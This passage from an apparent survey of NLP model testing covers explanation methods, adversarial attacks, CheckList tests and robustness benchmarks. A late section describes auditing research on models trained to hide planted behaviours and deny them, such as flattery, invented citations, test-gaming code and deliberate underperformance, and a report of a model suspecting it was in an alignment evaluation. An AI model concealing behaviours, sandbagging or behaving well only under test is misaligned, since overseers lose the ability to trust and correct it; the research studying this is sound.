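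These participants could at least see the background in every image. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where nobody suspects the shortcut. They again used images, this time X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding this signal to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if the share was below 10% for every signal.

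Attributions highlighted the tag in both faulty and sound models. On the dog photographs, four attribution methods were scored on how similar their output was to the picture expected from a model that relies on the tag. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty models and from 0.73 to 0.81 for sound models, which ignored the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the model relied on it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

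The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned only some participants about possible false signals. One group saw SmoothGrad attributions. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. A third saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The table gives median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5.

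| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations had some effect, since people without a warning rated the faulty model 3 with an explanation and 4 without one. But only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV shares a weakness with CheckList tests, because both require the user to name the suspicious concept in advance.

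For text, *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* adds the problem of choosing which predictions to explain. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews and trained BERT on the rest. On test sentences with "movie", accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as random guessing. Attributions for some of these sentences clearly showed the fault, marking "movie" as strongly positive. But fewer than 3.3% of the test sentences contained the word, so a developer picking sentences at random would need to read at least 21 explanations for an even chance of seeing one with "movie".

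Explanations can be more useful after a probe has found the fault. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. They first measured the effect by swapping names, as in an invariance test. With the "negative" actor's name, GPT-2's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54%, and with the "positive" actor's name, its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33%.

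They then looked inside the model at its attention heads, the components that move information between words. A few heads reacted to the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off such heads greatly reduced the effect of the names and did little harm otherwise. The researchers could not have learned which heads to switch off from the name swaps alone.

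### Using attributions to design an attack

Mudrakarta and colleagues used explanations to decide what to probe. One model they studied answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as "first", which picks the top row. Using integrated gradients, they found that these choices often depended on words with little content. For example, "not" could trigger the operations "next", "last" and "min".

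The researchers used such trigger words to write four phrases that don't change a question's meaning, including "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", and added them to the start or end of each question. Individually, the phrases cut accuracy from 33.5% to between 10.0% and 23.5%. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered every version correctly, accuracy fell to 3.3%.

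Any added phrase might confuse a model, so the researchers also tried two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", whose words had low attributions. Together these cut accuracy only to 27.1%. The first two of the four attack phrases, a fairer comparison than all four, cut it to 5.6%. This suggests that the attributions helped to pick out harmful words.

Mudrakarta and colleagues got a similar result with a model that answers questions about images. Three phrases built from high-attribution words lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, while three control phrases lowered it to 46.9%. The attributions also suggested that the model ignored most of each question. It answered "very" whether asked how symmetrical or how spherical the white bricks on a building were. With every word except "color" deleted from all the questions, it kept more than half of its original accuracy. Much of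 that came from the images, since the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy even with empty questions.

They also used attributions to predict which of Jia and Liang's added sentences would fool a reading comprehension model. Of 1,000 such sentences, 508 succeeded. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective from the question that had a high attribution, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% otherwise. Adding the missing word made some failed attacks work.

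These experiments are evidence of the models' limitations, and they also support the attributions. If the attribution scores had been unrelated to what the models were doing, phrases built from high-scoring words should have done no more damage than the control phrases.

### Probes and interpretability tools on the same models

More recent studies compare the two approaches directly on large language models with planted faults. Their interpretability tools usually examine a model's internal activity rather than score input words, but they too are meant to explain the model's outputs.

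The largest comparison is *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained it not to admit this. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that one of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

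With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box techniques in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a plain text outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply, raised it to 51.6%.

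Without the helper model, these techniques were no better than conversation, so the variety of the prompts mattered more than the technique. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. The tools made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

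An interpretability tool can help find a limitation, but someone still has to turn the internal clue into a specific prediction about what the model will do, and test it. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often name. The features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Another model secretly wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder's features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

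Two other studies also found that methods using only outputs perform well. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. Black-box techniques were the best at revealing the secrets, and interpretability tools helped but were less effective. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in behaviour between models. They found that using a language model to describe the differences worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

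These comparisons somewhat favour probes, because an investigator only has to name a behaviour or a secret, not explain how the model produces it. The planted faults are also narrow, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults which arise in ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. Black-box methods do not always perform better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier study by Taylor and colleagues, which found black-box access insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

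*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) changes the model instead of searching for prompts that reveal a hidden behaviour. It reports that briefly training a small part of the model on a fixed set of prompts and responses can bring out the behaviour, even when the investigator doesn't know what normally triggers it. The evidence so far comes from controlled settings and doesn't include a comparison with other auditing methods.

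## What does a failed or a passed test show?

A failed test is evidence against a model only if the expected answer is right for the text the model actually received. A pass is evidence of a skill only if a model without the skill would probably have failed.

### Edits that change the correct answer

Most attacks on text are designed on the assumption that their edits don't change the correct label. Atanasova and colleagues found that in fact-checking, the edits often do change it. For example, a trigger such as "none" can reverse the meaning of a claim that the evidence supports. The verdict "refutes" is then correct, but it still counts as an error in the attack's score.

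They searched for triggers that change one of the three verdicts to another, in all six directions, and looked at the three best for each. Eight of these 18 triggers were negation words, compared with only one when the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning. The table gives the fact-checker's F1, averaged over the ten best triggers in each direction.

| True verdict → target verdict | No trigger | Ordinary triggers | Meaning-preserving triggers |
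|---|---|---|---|
| Supports → refutes | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Supports → not enough information | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Refutes → supports | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Refutes → not enough information | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Not enough information → refutes | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Not enough information → supports | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Preserving the meaning made a very large difference in the first row but only 3 to 11 points' difference in the others. Even the first row is ambiguous, because a model that had learned to answer "refutes" whenever "nothing" appeared would get the same score as one that interpreted the altered claims correctly.

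Atanasova and colleagues raise the same objection to the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found for natural language inference. The objection is plausible for "nobody", but it doesn't explain why "tv", which doesn't reverse a hypothesis, still cut one model's accuracy on entailment examples to 1.45%.

The remedy is to have people label the altered text. When Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2 write 156 new claims around the meaning-preserving triggers, they aimed for 52 with each verdict. Manual annotation found 67 "supports", 28 "refutes" and 61 "not enough information". Without it, they would have counted many of GPT-2's mistakes as errors by the fact-checker.

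### Counting only the attacks that work

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, measured how much this matters for five black-box attacks: TextFooler, BAE, TextBugger, PWWS and DeepWordBug. Each one edits the words or letters of an input until the model's prediction changes. Researchers usually calculate the attack success rate (ASR) as

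ASR_old = (1/|C|) Σ_{x∈C} 1[ f(x′) ≠ y(x) ]

where C is the set of examples that the model f originally got right, x′ is the edited version of x, y(x) is the correct label of x, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This formula compares the new prediction with the old label, so an attack can count as a success even when the edit has made the new prediction correct.

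Gupta and colleagues added two conditions. The edit must leave the correct label unchanged, and a detector d, which looks for attacks, must accept the edited text as real:

ASR_new = (1/|C|) Σ_{x∈C} 1[ f(x′) ≠ y(x) and y(x′) = y(x) and d(x′) = real ]

For example, suppose a model gets 100 examples right and an attack changes its prediction on 90 of them. In 35 of the 90, the edit also changes the correct label. The detector flags 40 of the other 55. The old success rate is 90%, and the new one, which counts only the remaining 15 examples, is 15%.

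The detector was a BERT model trained to tell ordinary examples from ones edited by TextFooler. A detector that flagged everything would reduce every attack's success to zero, so the researchers also measured false alarms. Theirs flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI examples and 0.8% of those from AGNews, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic.

They attacked 19 models, using 100 examples from each dataset. On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, was 94.9% by the old formula and 6% by the new one. Averaged over the models, three of the five attacks changed the correct label of about 40% of the MNLI examples, and BAE changed even more. On AGNews, the attacks changed the correct label of 11% to 32% of the examples. A lower share makes sense for AGNews because replacing a few words can easily break an entailment but rarely turns a sports story into a business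 story.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, point out one reason why labels change. Many methods replace a word with one that has a similar embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. "Good" and "bad" therefore often have similar embeddings, but swapping them reverses the sentiment of a review.

Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether a label had changed, and estimated that it was wrong 10% to 20% of the time. If GPT-4 is as likely to misjudge a changed label as an unchanged one, a measured share of 40% changed labels means a true share of 33% to 38%. Even if it was wrong 20% of the time and every error was reporting a change that hadn't happened, 20% of the labels would still have changed. The finding that these attacks often change the correct label therefore seems to hold despite GPT-4's errors.

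The drop from 94.9% to 6% is harder to interpret because it combines changed labels with detected attacks. If TextFooler changed about 40% of the labels, this alone would have left a success rate of at least 55%, so the detector would account for more than half of the drop. The detector was trained on TextFooler's edits, but it also caught between 40% and 84% of the valid MNLI examples from each attack it hadn't seen, except BAE, which evaded it more often. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which changes letters, fell by 51.5 percentage points on MNLI and 20.3 on AGNews.

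Whether detected attacks should count depends on the purpose of the test. For someone who runs a moderation service, an attack has failed if a filter stops it, but someone looking for a model's limitations would still count it as a model error if the input's correct label is unchanged.

### Expected answers that are open to dispute

A test can also be unsound even when it doesn't perturb its inputs. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, note that SST-2 has only two labels, while CheckList's sentiment suite has a third, "neutral". When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the BERT model they had trained on SST-2, it failed 94.6% of the neutral cases like "That is a private aircraft" and 98.4% of those like "This aircraft is not private."

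These results show that a model trained on two labels does badly with three, which matters to anyone who wants to use it that way. They show almost nothing about how BERT handles "not", since it fails nearly every case with or without the word. The comparison does show something about how the commercial services handle negation, because they can answer "neutral". Microsoft's failed none of the plain neutral sentences but 40.4% of the negated ones, and Amazon's failure rate rose from 4.8% to 74.2%.

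Sometimes a printed label is wrong. In their published table of CheckList tests, Ribeiro and colleagues give "negative" as the expected label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes.", although the opinion is clearly positive.

The "negative" label for praise is probably a misprint in the table and not an error in the test. BERT failed only 3.6% of the test's cases and RoBERTa 3.0%. Both models almost always recognised words like "extraordinary" in simple sentences, so they should have failed far more often if the test had expected "negative" for praise. Ribeiro and colleagues released the full suite with the saved predictions of all five models, so anyone can check the expected label for a case.

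Other labels are a matter of judgement. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska use a template that produces sentences like "This thriller movie is not extremely bad" and expect the label "positive". But someone who calls a film "not extremely bad" hasn't really praised it. CheckList accepts either "positive" or "neutral" for "The food is not poor", which makes the test easier to pass but a failure harder to dispute.

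If a model might not know what the tester expects, the tester can state it in the prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth wrote instructions such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer" for the behaviours tested in HateCheck and the three CheckList suites, and added them to the prompts of seven language models. The instructions made the smaller models worse on average but helped those with about three billion parameters or more. ChatGPT improved on four of five tasks.

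This suggests that some failures come from unstated expectations, but it isn't conclusive, because an instruction about typos might also make a model better at handling them. No model improved on every task, so stating the expectation clearly isn't always enough.

### Two hundred sentences from one template

Suppose a tester fills the template "I thought the {THING} would be {ADJECTIVE}, but it wasn't." with 20 things and 10 adjectives, and a model fails all 200 sentences. This is good evidence that the model can't handle this construction, whatever words fill it. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't handle negation in general, because the tester has tried only one kind of negation.

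The usual margin of error hides this problem. For a failure rate p over n independent cases, the standard error, a measure of how far the result is likely to be off by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Cases are independent if the result on one gives no information about the result on another. Sentences from the same template rarely meet this condition. If their results have a correlation of ρ, then as evidence about negation in general, n of them are worth only

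n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 sentences are worth about 10 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 2.

The correlation is probably high in many published tests, because their failure rates are often close to 0% or 100%. For example, BERT failed every case and RoBERTa failed none on questions about someone's life before and after becoming an agent. In HANS, BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap sentences was 39% with one template and 0% with another.

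The solution is to write more templates and report the results for each one. Suppose a tester writes ten templates for negation, fills each in 20 ways, and finds that the model fails every sentence from three templates and none from the other seven. The failure rate is 30%. Treating the 200 sentences as independent gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, but treating the ten templates as the sample gives 14. The second figure is the appropriate one for a claim about negation in general, though it assumes that the ten templates are a fair sample of the ways people negate things, which is hard to guarantee.

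Filling a template in many ways is still worthwhile because it shows whether a failure depends on particular words. Some participants in the CheckList user study missed bugs because their tests lacked this variety.

### Test sets made of a model's errors

Some researchers build test sets adversarially, by asking crowdworkers to try inputs on a model until it makes a mistake and then collecting the inputs it got wrong. This produces difficult examples and can reveal gaps in the training data. But Bowman argues that a score on such a set can't measure a model's absolute ability. Any model that makes errors, however few, will score 0% on a set made only of those errors.

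A test set built from one model's errors can give misleading comparisons between models. Suppose model A gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong, model B gets 30% wrong, and crowdworkers collect 500 of A's errors as a test set. A scores 0% on it. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B scores about 70%, although it is far worse on ordinary inputs. A third model that closely resembles A would also score badly, however capable it was.

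The same could happen to a person. In many language tasks, a large share of the disagreements between annotators are differences of judgement, not mistakes, so even a careful and well-qualified annotator will disagree with the majority on some examples. Because the majority's answer becomes the official label, this annotator would score 0% on a test set made of those examples.

Bowman found several papers that overlooked this. Talmor and colleagues, for instance, cited results on an adversarially collected set as evidence that language models ignore negation. Another approach, removing the examples that a group of weaker models gets right, avoids the most direct version of the problem, but Bowman warns that it can still distort scores by an arbitrary amount.

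The argument applies only to absolute scores. Bowman treats whether such sets can rank models fairly as a separate question. Each example in them is still a real error if its label is right, but the score doesn't measure how common such errors are.

### How often does a failure matter in use?

On SST-2, BERT handles negation almost as well as everything else. About 157 of the 872 validation sentences (18%) contain a negation, and BERT classifies 91.5% of these correctly. The 13 or so it gets wrong make up about 21% of its errors on the whole set. RoBERTa gets 93.9% of the negated sentences right, compared with 94.8% overall. Yet BERT failed most of the CheckList cases in which the negation came at the end or a few neutral words separated it from the praise.

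Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the original dataset is misleading and that their tests are a more precise measure of how well a model handles negation. The template sentences lack the other clues that a film review usually contains, and a model that handles negation in general shouldn't need those clues.

One could also argue that the test sentences are too unlike the text that models are used on. People rarely write "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", and if real sentences nearly always contain other clues, a model that uses those clues will nearly always be right. The overall accuracy a model loses on a construction is its failure rate on that construction multiplied by how often the construction occurs. If one tweet in 2,000 ends in "but it wasn't" and a model gets 85% of these wrong, it loses about 0.04 percentage points of accuracy.

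Both arguments are right about different claims. The tests are good evidence that BERT's 91.5% doesn't come from a general ability to handle negation, but they don't show how many errors users would see. SST-2 doesn't show this either if the users are an airline's customers, since its sentences come from film reviews. The best evidence would be a human-labelled sample of the airline's own messages that contain negation.

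The importance of a failure depends on more than its frequency. A moderation system that removes posts quoting hate speech in order to criticise it may have high overall accuracy, but its errors all affect the same group of people. A rare failure can also become common once someone trying to evade a filter discovers it.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that the definition of robustness should itself be based on linguistic phenomena. By the usual definition, which comes from image recognition, a model is robust if its prediction stays the same for every input within a small distance of the original. They have three objections to using this for text:

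- If the distance is between embeddings, most of the nearby points don't correspond to any word. A model can fail the test because of a point that nobody could ever type.
- If the definition allows only real words, it still covers little more than swapping and deleting words. A model could be robust around "the movie was good" and fail on "an enjoyable thriller".
- Nothing guarantees that a nearby text has the same correct label.

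They propose to start instead from a linguistic rule, such as "negate the sentiment", which produces new sentences with known labels. If p is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and p′ its accuracy on the new sentences, the model is robust to the rule when

average p′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small tolerance. The prediction doesn't have to stay the same. If the rule reverses the label, the prediction should be reversed too.

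This definition fits how people judge language better than a distance does, and it gives a clear threshold. But the result depends on which sentences represent the rule. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested BERT, which had 90% accuracy on SST-2, on their own template sentences and on a collection of difficult sentences compiled by Barnes and colleagues. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Phenomenon | Templates | Collected sentences |
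|---|---|---|
| Negation | 79 | 86 |
| Mixed sentiment | 70 | 60 |
| Sarcasm | 85 | 71 |

With a tolerance of five percentage points, BERT needs 85% accuracy to count as robust to negation, which it reaches on the collected sentences but not on the templates. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska consider the results similar enough for templates to be a solid alternative. Mixed sentiment is the hardest of the three phenomena on both sets, but accuracy differs between the sets by 6 to 14 points, and neither set is consistently harder. The gap was larger for a small, simple network, which had 40% accuracy on the negation templates and 63% on the collected sentences. Accuracy on templates is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on other text, even for the same phenomenon.

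### What does a pass show?

A model that passes one kind of test can fail another. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained some of their small networks with a method that keeps predictions stable under small changes to the embeddings. These networks became robust in the usual sense but still couldn't handle negation. On the negation templates, the simplest networks scored 40% with ordinary training and 39% or 42% with the robust method, depending on the size of the change they were trained to withstand. Another type improved from 38% to 50% or 47%, which is still no better than guessing. On mixed sentiment, the simplest networks fell from 47% to less than 30%.

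Any test suite covers only a subset of the phenomena that matter, according to *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023). For example, CheckList's sentiment suite tests whether changing the name of a person or a place affects the prediction. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that it doesn't test organisation names, which shouldn't affect the prediction either. Similarly, the commercial services passed CheckList's fairness test by calling sentences like "I am a black woman" neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

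How much a pass shows also depends on the number of cases. If a model passes 200 independent cases, its true failure rate on that kind of input could still be about 1.5%, since a model with that rate would pass all 200 about 5% of the time. If the 200 cases come from one template, this bound applies only to sentences from that template.

Tests of datasets have the same weakness. To check for artifacts, researchers often train a classifier on only part of each input, as Gururangan and colleagues did with SNLI's hypotheses. If the classifier does well, the dataset has artifacts. If it does badly, researchers may conclude that the dataset requires the intended skill, but Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that this doesn't follow.

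They constructed a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise (A, C or E) and another in each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two words together determine the label:

| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

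Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label. If a dataset consisted of just these nine combinations, a classifier that was given only the premise or only the hypothesis could do no better than chance. A model that was given both could get every label right by memorising the table, without understanding any of the sentences.

Feng and colleagues then looked for shortcuts of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. Another model that also saw the last noun of the premise got 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the examples the first model got wrong, which researchers would call "hard".

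In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". A person couldn't tell from this whether the premise contradicts the hypothesis. The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in the training captions smile at cameras. This shortcut didn't work on the other 85% of the hard examples, but they may contain other shortcuts that nobody has looked for.

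Making a dataset harder for weak models doesn't solve the problem either. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, used wrong answers selected to fool a group of simpler classifiers, but BERT solved it easily. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every shortcut a model might use. Anyone who could write all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

A pass may not hold even for a retrained copy of the same model. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained BERT five times in each of two sizes, changing only the random seed. After further training on SST-2, the five smaller models averaged 91.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But they differed much more on tests for stereotypes. On the CrowS-Pairs test, 50% means that a model prefers stereotypes no more often than their opposites. The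 models averaged 68.9% on religious stereotypes, with a standard deviation of 8 points. StereoSet, another test of the same thing, gave an average of 51.8%, which would suggest almost no bias.

These tests compare the probabilities that a pretrained model gives to sentences. Tests of a finished classifier may not be more stable, since retraining BERT on MNLI gave results on HANS that varied by nearly ten points. Aribandi and colleagues recommend applying a result only to the exact version of the model that produced it. A company that retrains its model should therefore run its tests again, even if nothing else has changed.

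Newer models present another difficulty, because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during testing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in such a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

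## Do newer and larger models still fail such tests?

Many of the failures described so far come from models built between 2016 and 2020. In 2021, Bowman warned that researchers often cite such failures as if current models shared them. For example, an award-winning paper from 2020 cited Jia and Liang's SQuAD results from 2017 as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

Bowman collected the scores that later models had reached on the same data. The table gives F1 in per cent.

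| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | One random added sentence | Most damaging added sentence (AddSent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several copies combined) | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

F1 on AddSent rose from 39 to 69 in two years. XLNet's score still dropped 20 points because of the added sentence, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. In 2023, the best model that Gupta and colleagues tested scored 84.1% on AddSent, about 10 points below its score on ordinary SQuAD questions. Comparisons between the studies are rough because different groups may have scored the answers slightly differently.

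Bowman also looked at how old the models in analysis papers were. In a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. A later check of another 2021 conference found a two-year lag. Anyone who reviews the literature is therefore likely to compare the successes of the latest models with the failures of much older ones.

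Newer models can do much better than older ones. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, with very few training examples, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers can use in almost the same way, scored 96%. Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time, but thinks outdated claims damage researchers' credibility. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe someone who says the system doesn't understand language, and may then ignore the same person's warnings about bias.

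### What did size fix?

Gupta and colleagues tested whether larger and better-trained models still had the older problems. They fine-tuned 19 models, training each one further on a single task. The models had between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.

When detecting duplicate questions from QQP, all the models had held-out accuracy above 89%. Their accuracy on the 53 CheckList tests for the same task was much lower and varied more, down to 51% for OPT-125M, one of the smallest. Every model reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the tests and scored below 60% on 15% to 35% of them. On seven tests, which covered five capabilities, no model scored above 60%.

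Larger models generally did better on CheckList than smaller ones of the same family, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next, and on many of the tests where a model scored 95% or more, size made no difference. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better after fine-tuning than T5 with 11 billion.

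Some other old tests were no longer difficult. Gupta and colleagues collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from conference papers published between 2020 and 2022. In 14 pairs whose training and test data came from different sources, at least one model scored over 90% on held-out data from the training source and lost no more than 3 points on the other source. They advise robustness researchers to stop using these pairs.

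Models had mixed results on tests written to be hard. For each test, the table shows the highest score (%) among sufficiently accurate models and how far that score fell below the same model's ordinary held-out score. The best model can differ from row to row.

| Test | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews edited to reverse the sentiment | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
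| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| SNLI, Hard examples | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| SQuAD with AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| Question pairs that share most of their words (PAWS) | 50.9 | 42.2 |

In 2019, BERT averaged about 56% on the lexical overlap sentences in HANS, across both the cases where the shortcut works and those where it fails. By 2023 the best model had solved these sentences, but not the other two parts of HANS. The best score on the Hard part of SNLI was 72.7% in 2018. Accuracy on PAWS remained near chance, which fits the CheckList tests' earlier finding that QQP models had trouble with word order.

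Training data mattered as well as size. T5 with 11 billion parameters scored only 78.3% on the held-out part of WANLI, a more carefully built NLI dataset. But when the researchers trained it on WANLI, it did not break down on any part of HANS or on the Hard examples from SNLI. The study did not test commercial models or models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so it can't show whether the levelling off continued beyond 13 billion.

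### Getting the whole set right

Gupta and colleagues also used contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020. A contrast set is a small group of nearly identical examples made by editing one example from an existing test set, usually so that the correct answer changes. For instance, "The jokes are old, but I laughed until the end" is positive, while "The jokes are old, and I yawned until the end" is negative. The paired sentences in HateCheck follow the same idea.

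The usual measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every example right:

consistency = (1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} 1[ f(x) = y(x) for every x in s ]

where S is the collection of sets, f(x) the model's answer to example x, and y(x) the correct answer. Suppose there are ten pairs like the one about the jokes. A model gets nine of the original sentences and six of the edited ones right, and both sentences in five of the pairs. Its accuracy is 90% on the originals and 75% on all 20 sentences, but its consistency is only 50%. A model that relies on a shortcut can do well on the originals, but it will rarely get a whole set right.

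In 2023, Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions on many tasks. On every dataset, its score on the original examples was much higher than its consistency. Its consistency was much higher than that of the 2020 models on four datasets, but was still low on all of them except film reviews. On BoolQ and DROP, two reading comprehension datasets, its scores on the original examples improved without a matching gain in consistency.

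Some gap between accuracy and consistency is unavoidable, because getting several answers right is harder than getting one right. A model with 90% accuracy whose errors are unrelated would get every answer right in 81% of pairs and 66% of sets of four. A gap therefore doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, but a model that fails many sets can't be trusted to respond correctly to small changes that matter.

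The researchers also asked Flan-T5 to write out its reasoning before answering, but this did not improve consistency on any dataset. Taking the most common answer from several such attempts improved consistency on only two datasets.

### The same problem with other numbers

Flan-T5 wrote out its reasoning because it was prompted to. Since 2024, companies have released reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Many robustness tests for these models use mathematics problems, each with one answer that a program can check.

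Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the template idea to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers of people. They then generated 50 versions of each question.

They also changed the questions in two other ways. First, they added one or two clauses that change the answer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces that to $18.

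Second, they added a clause that seems relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the 25 models, all from 2024.

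| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

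Changing only the names and numbers lowered the stronger models' scores slightly. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider most of these drops statistically significant, but acknowledge that Ivanova and colleagues found otherwise using a different test. The two groups disagree about whether to treat the score on the original questions as exact. With only 100 questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could be due to chance.

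The extra clauses make a question harder, so a lower score on those questions doesn't mean the model failed to ignore irrelevant information. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the steep declines as a sign that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. That interpretation fits Phi-3-mini much better than o1-preview, whose accuracy barely changed.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a question causes the clearest failure. Every model in the table scored at least 15 points lower with the clause than on the same templates without it. Some models did no better when first shown eight solved versions of the same question.

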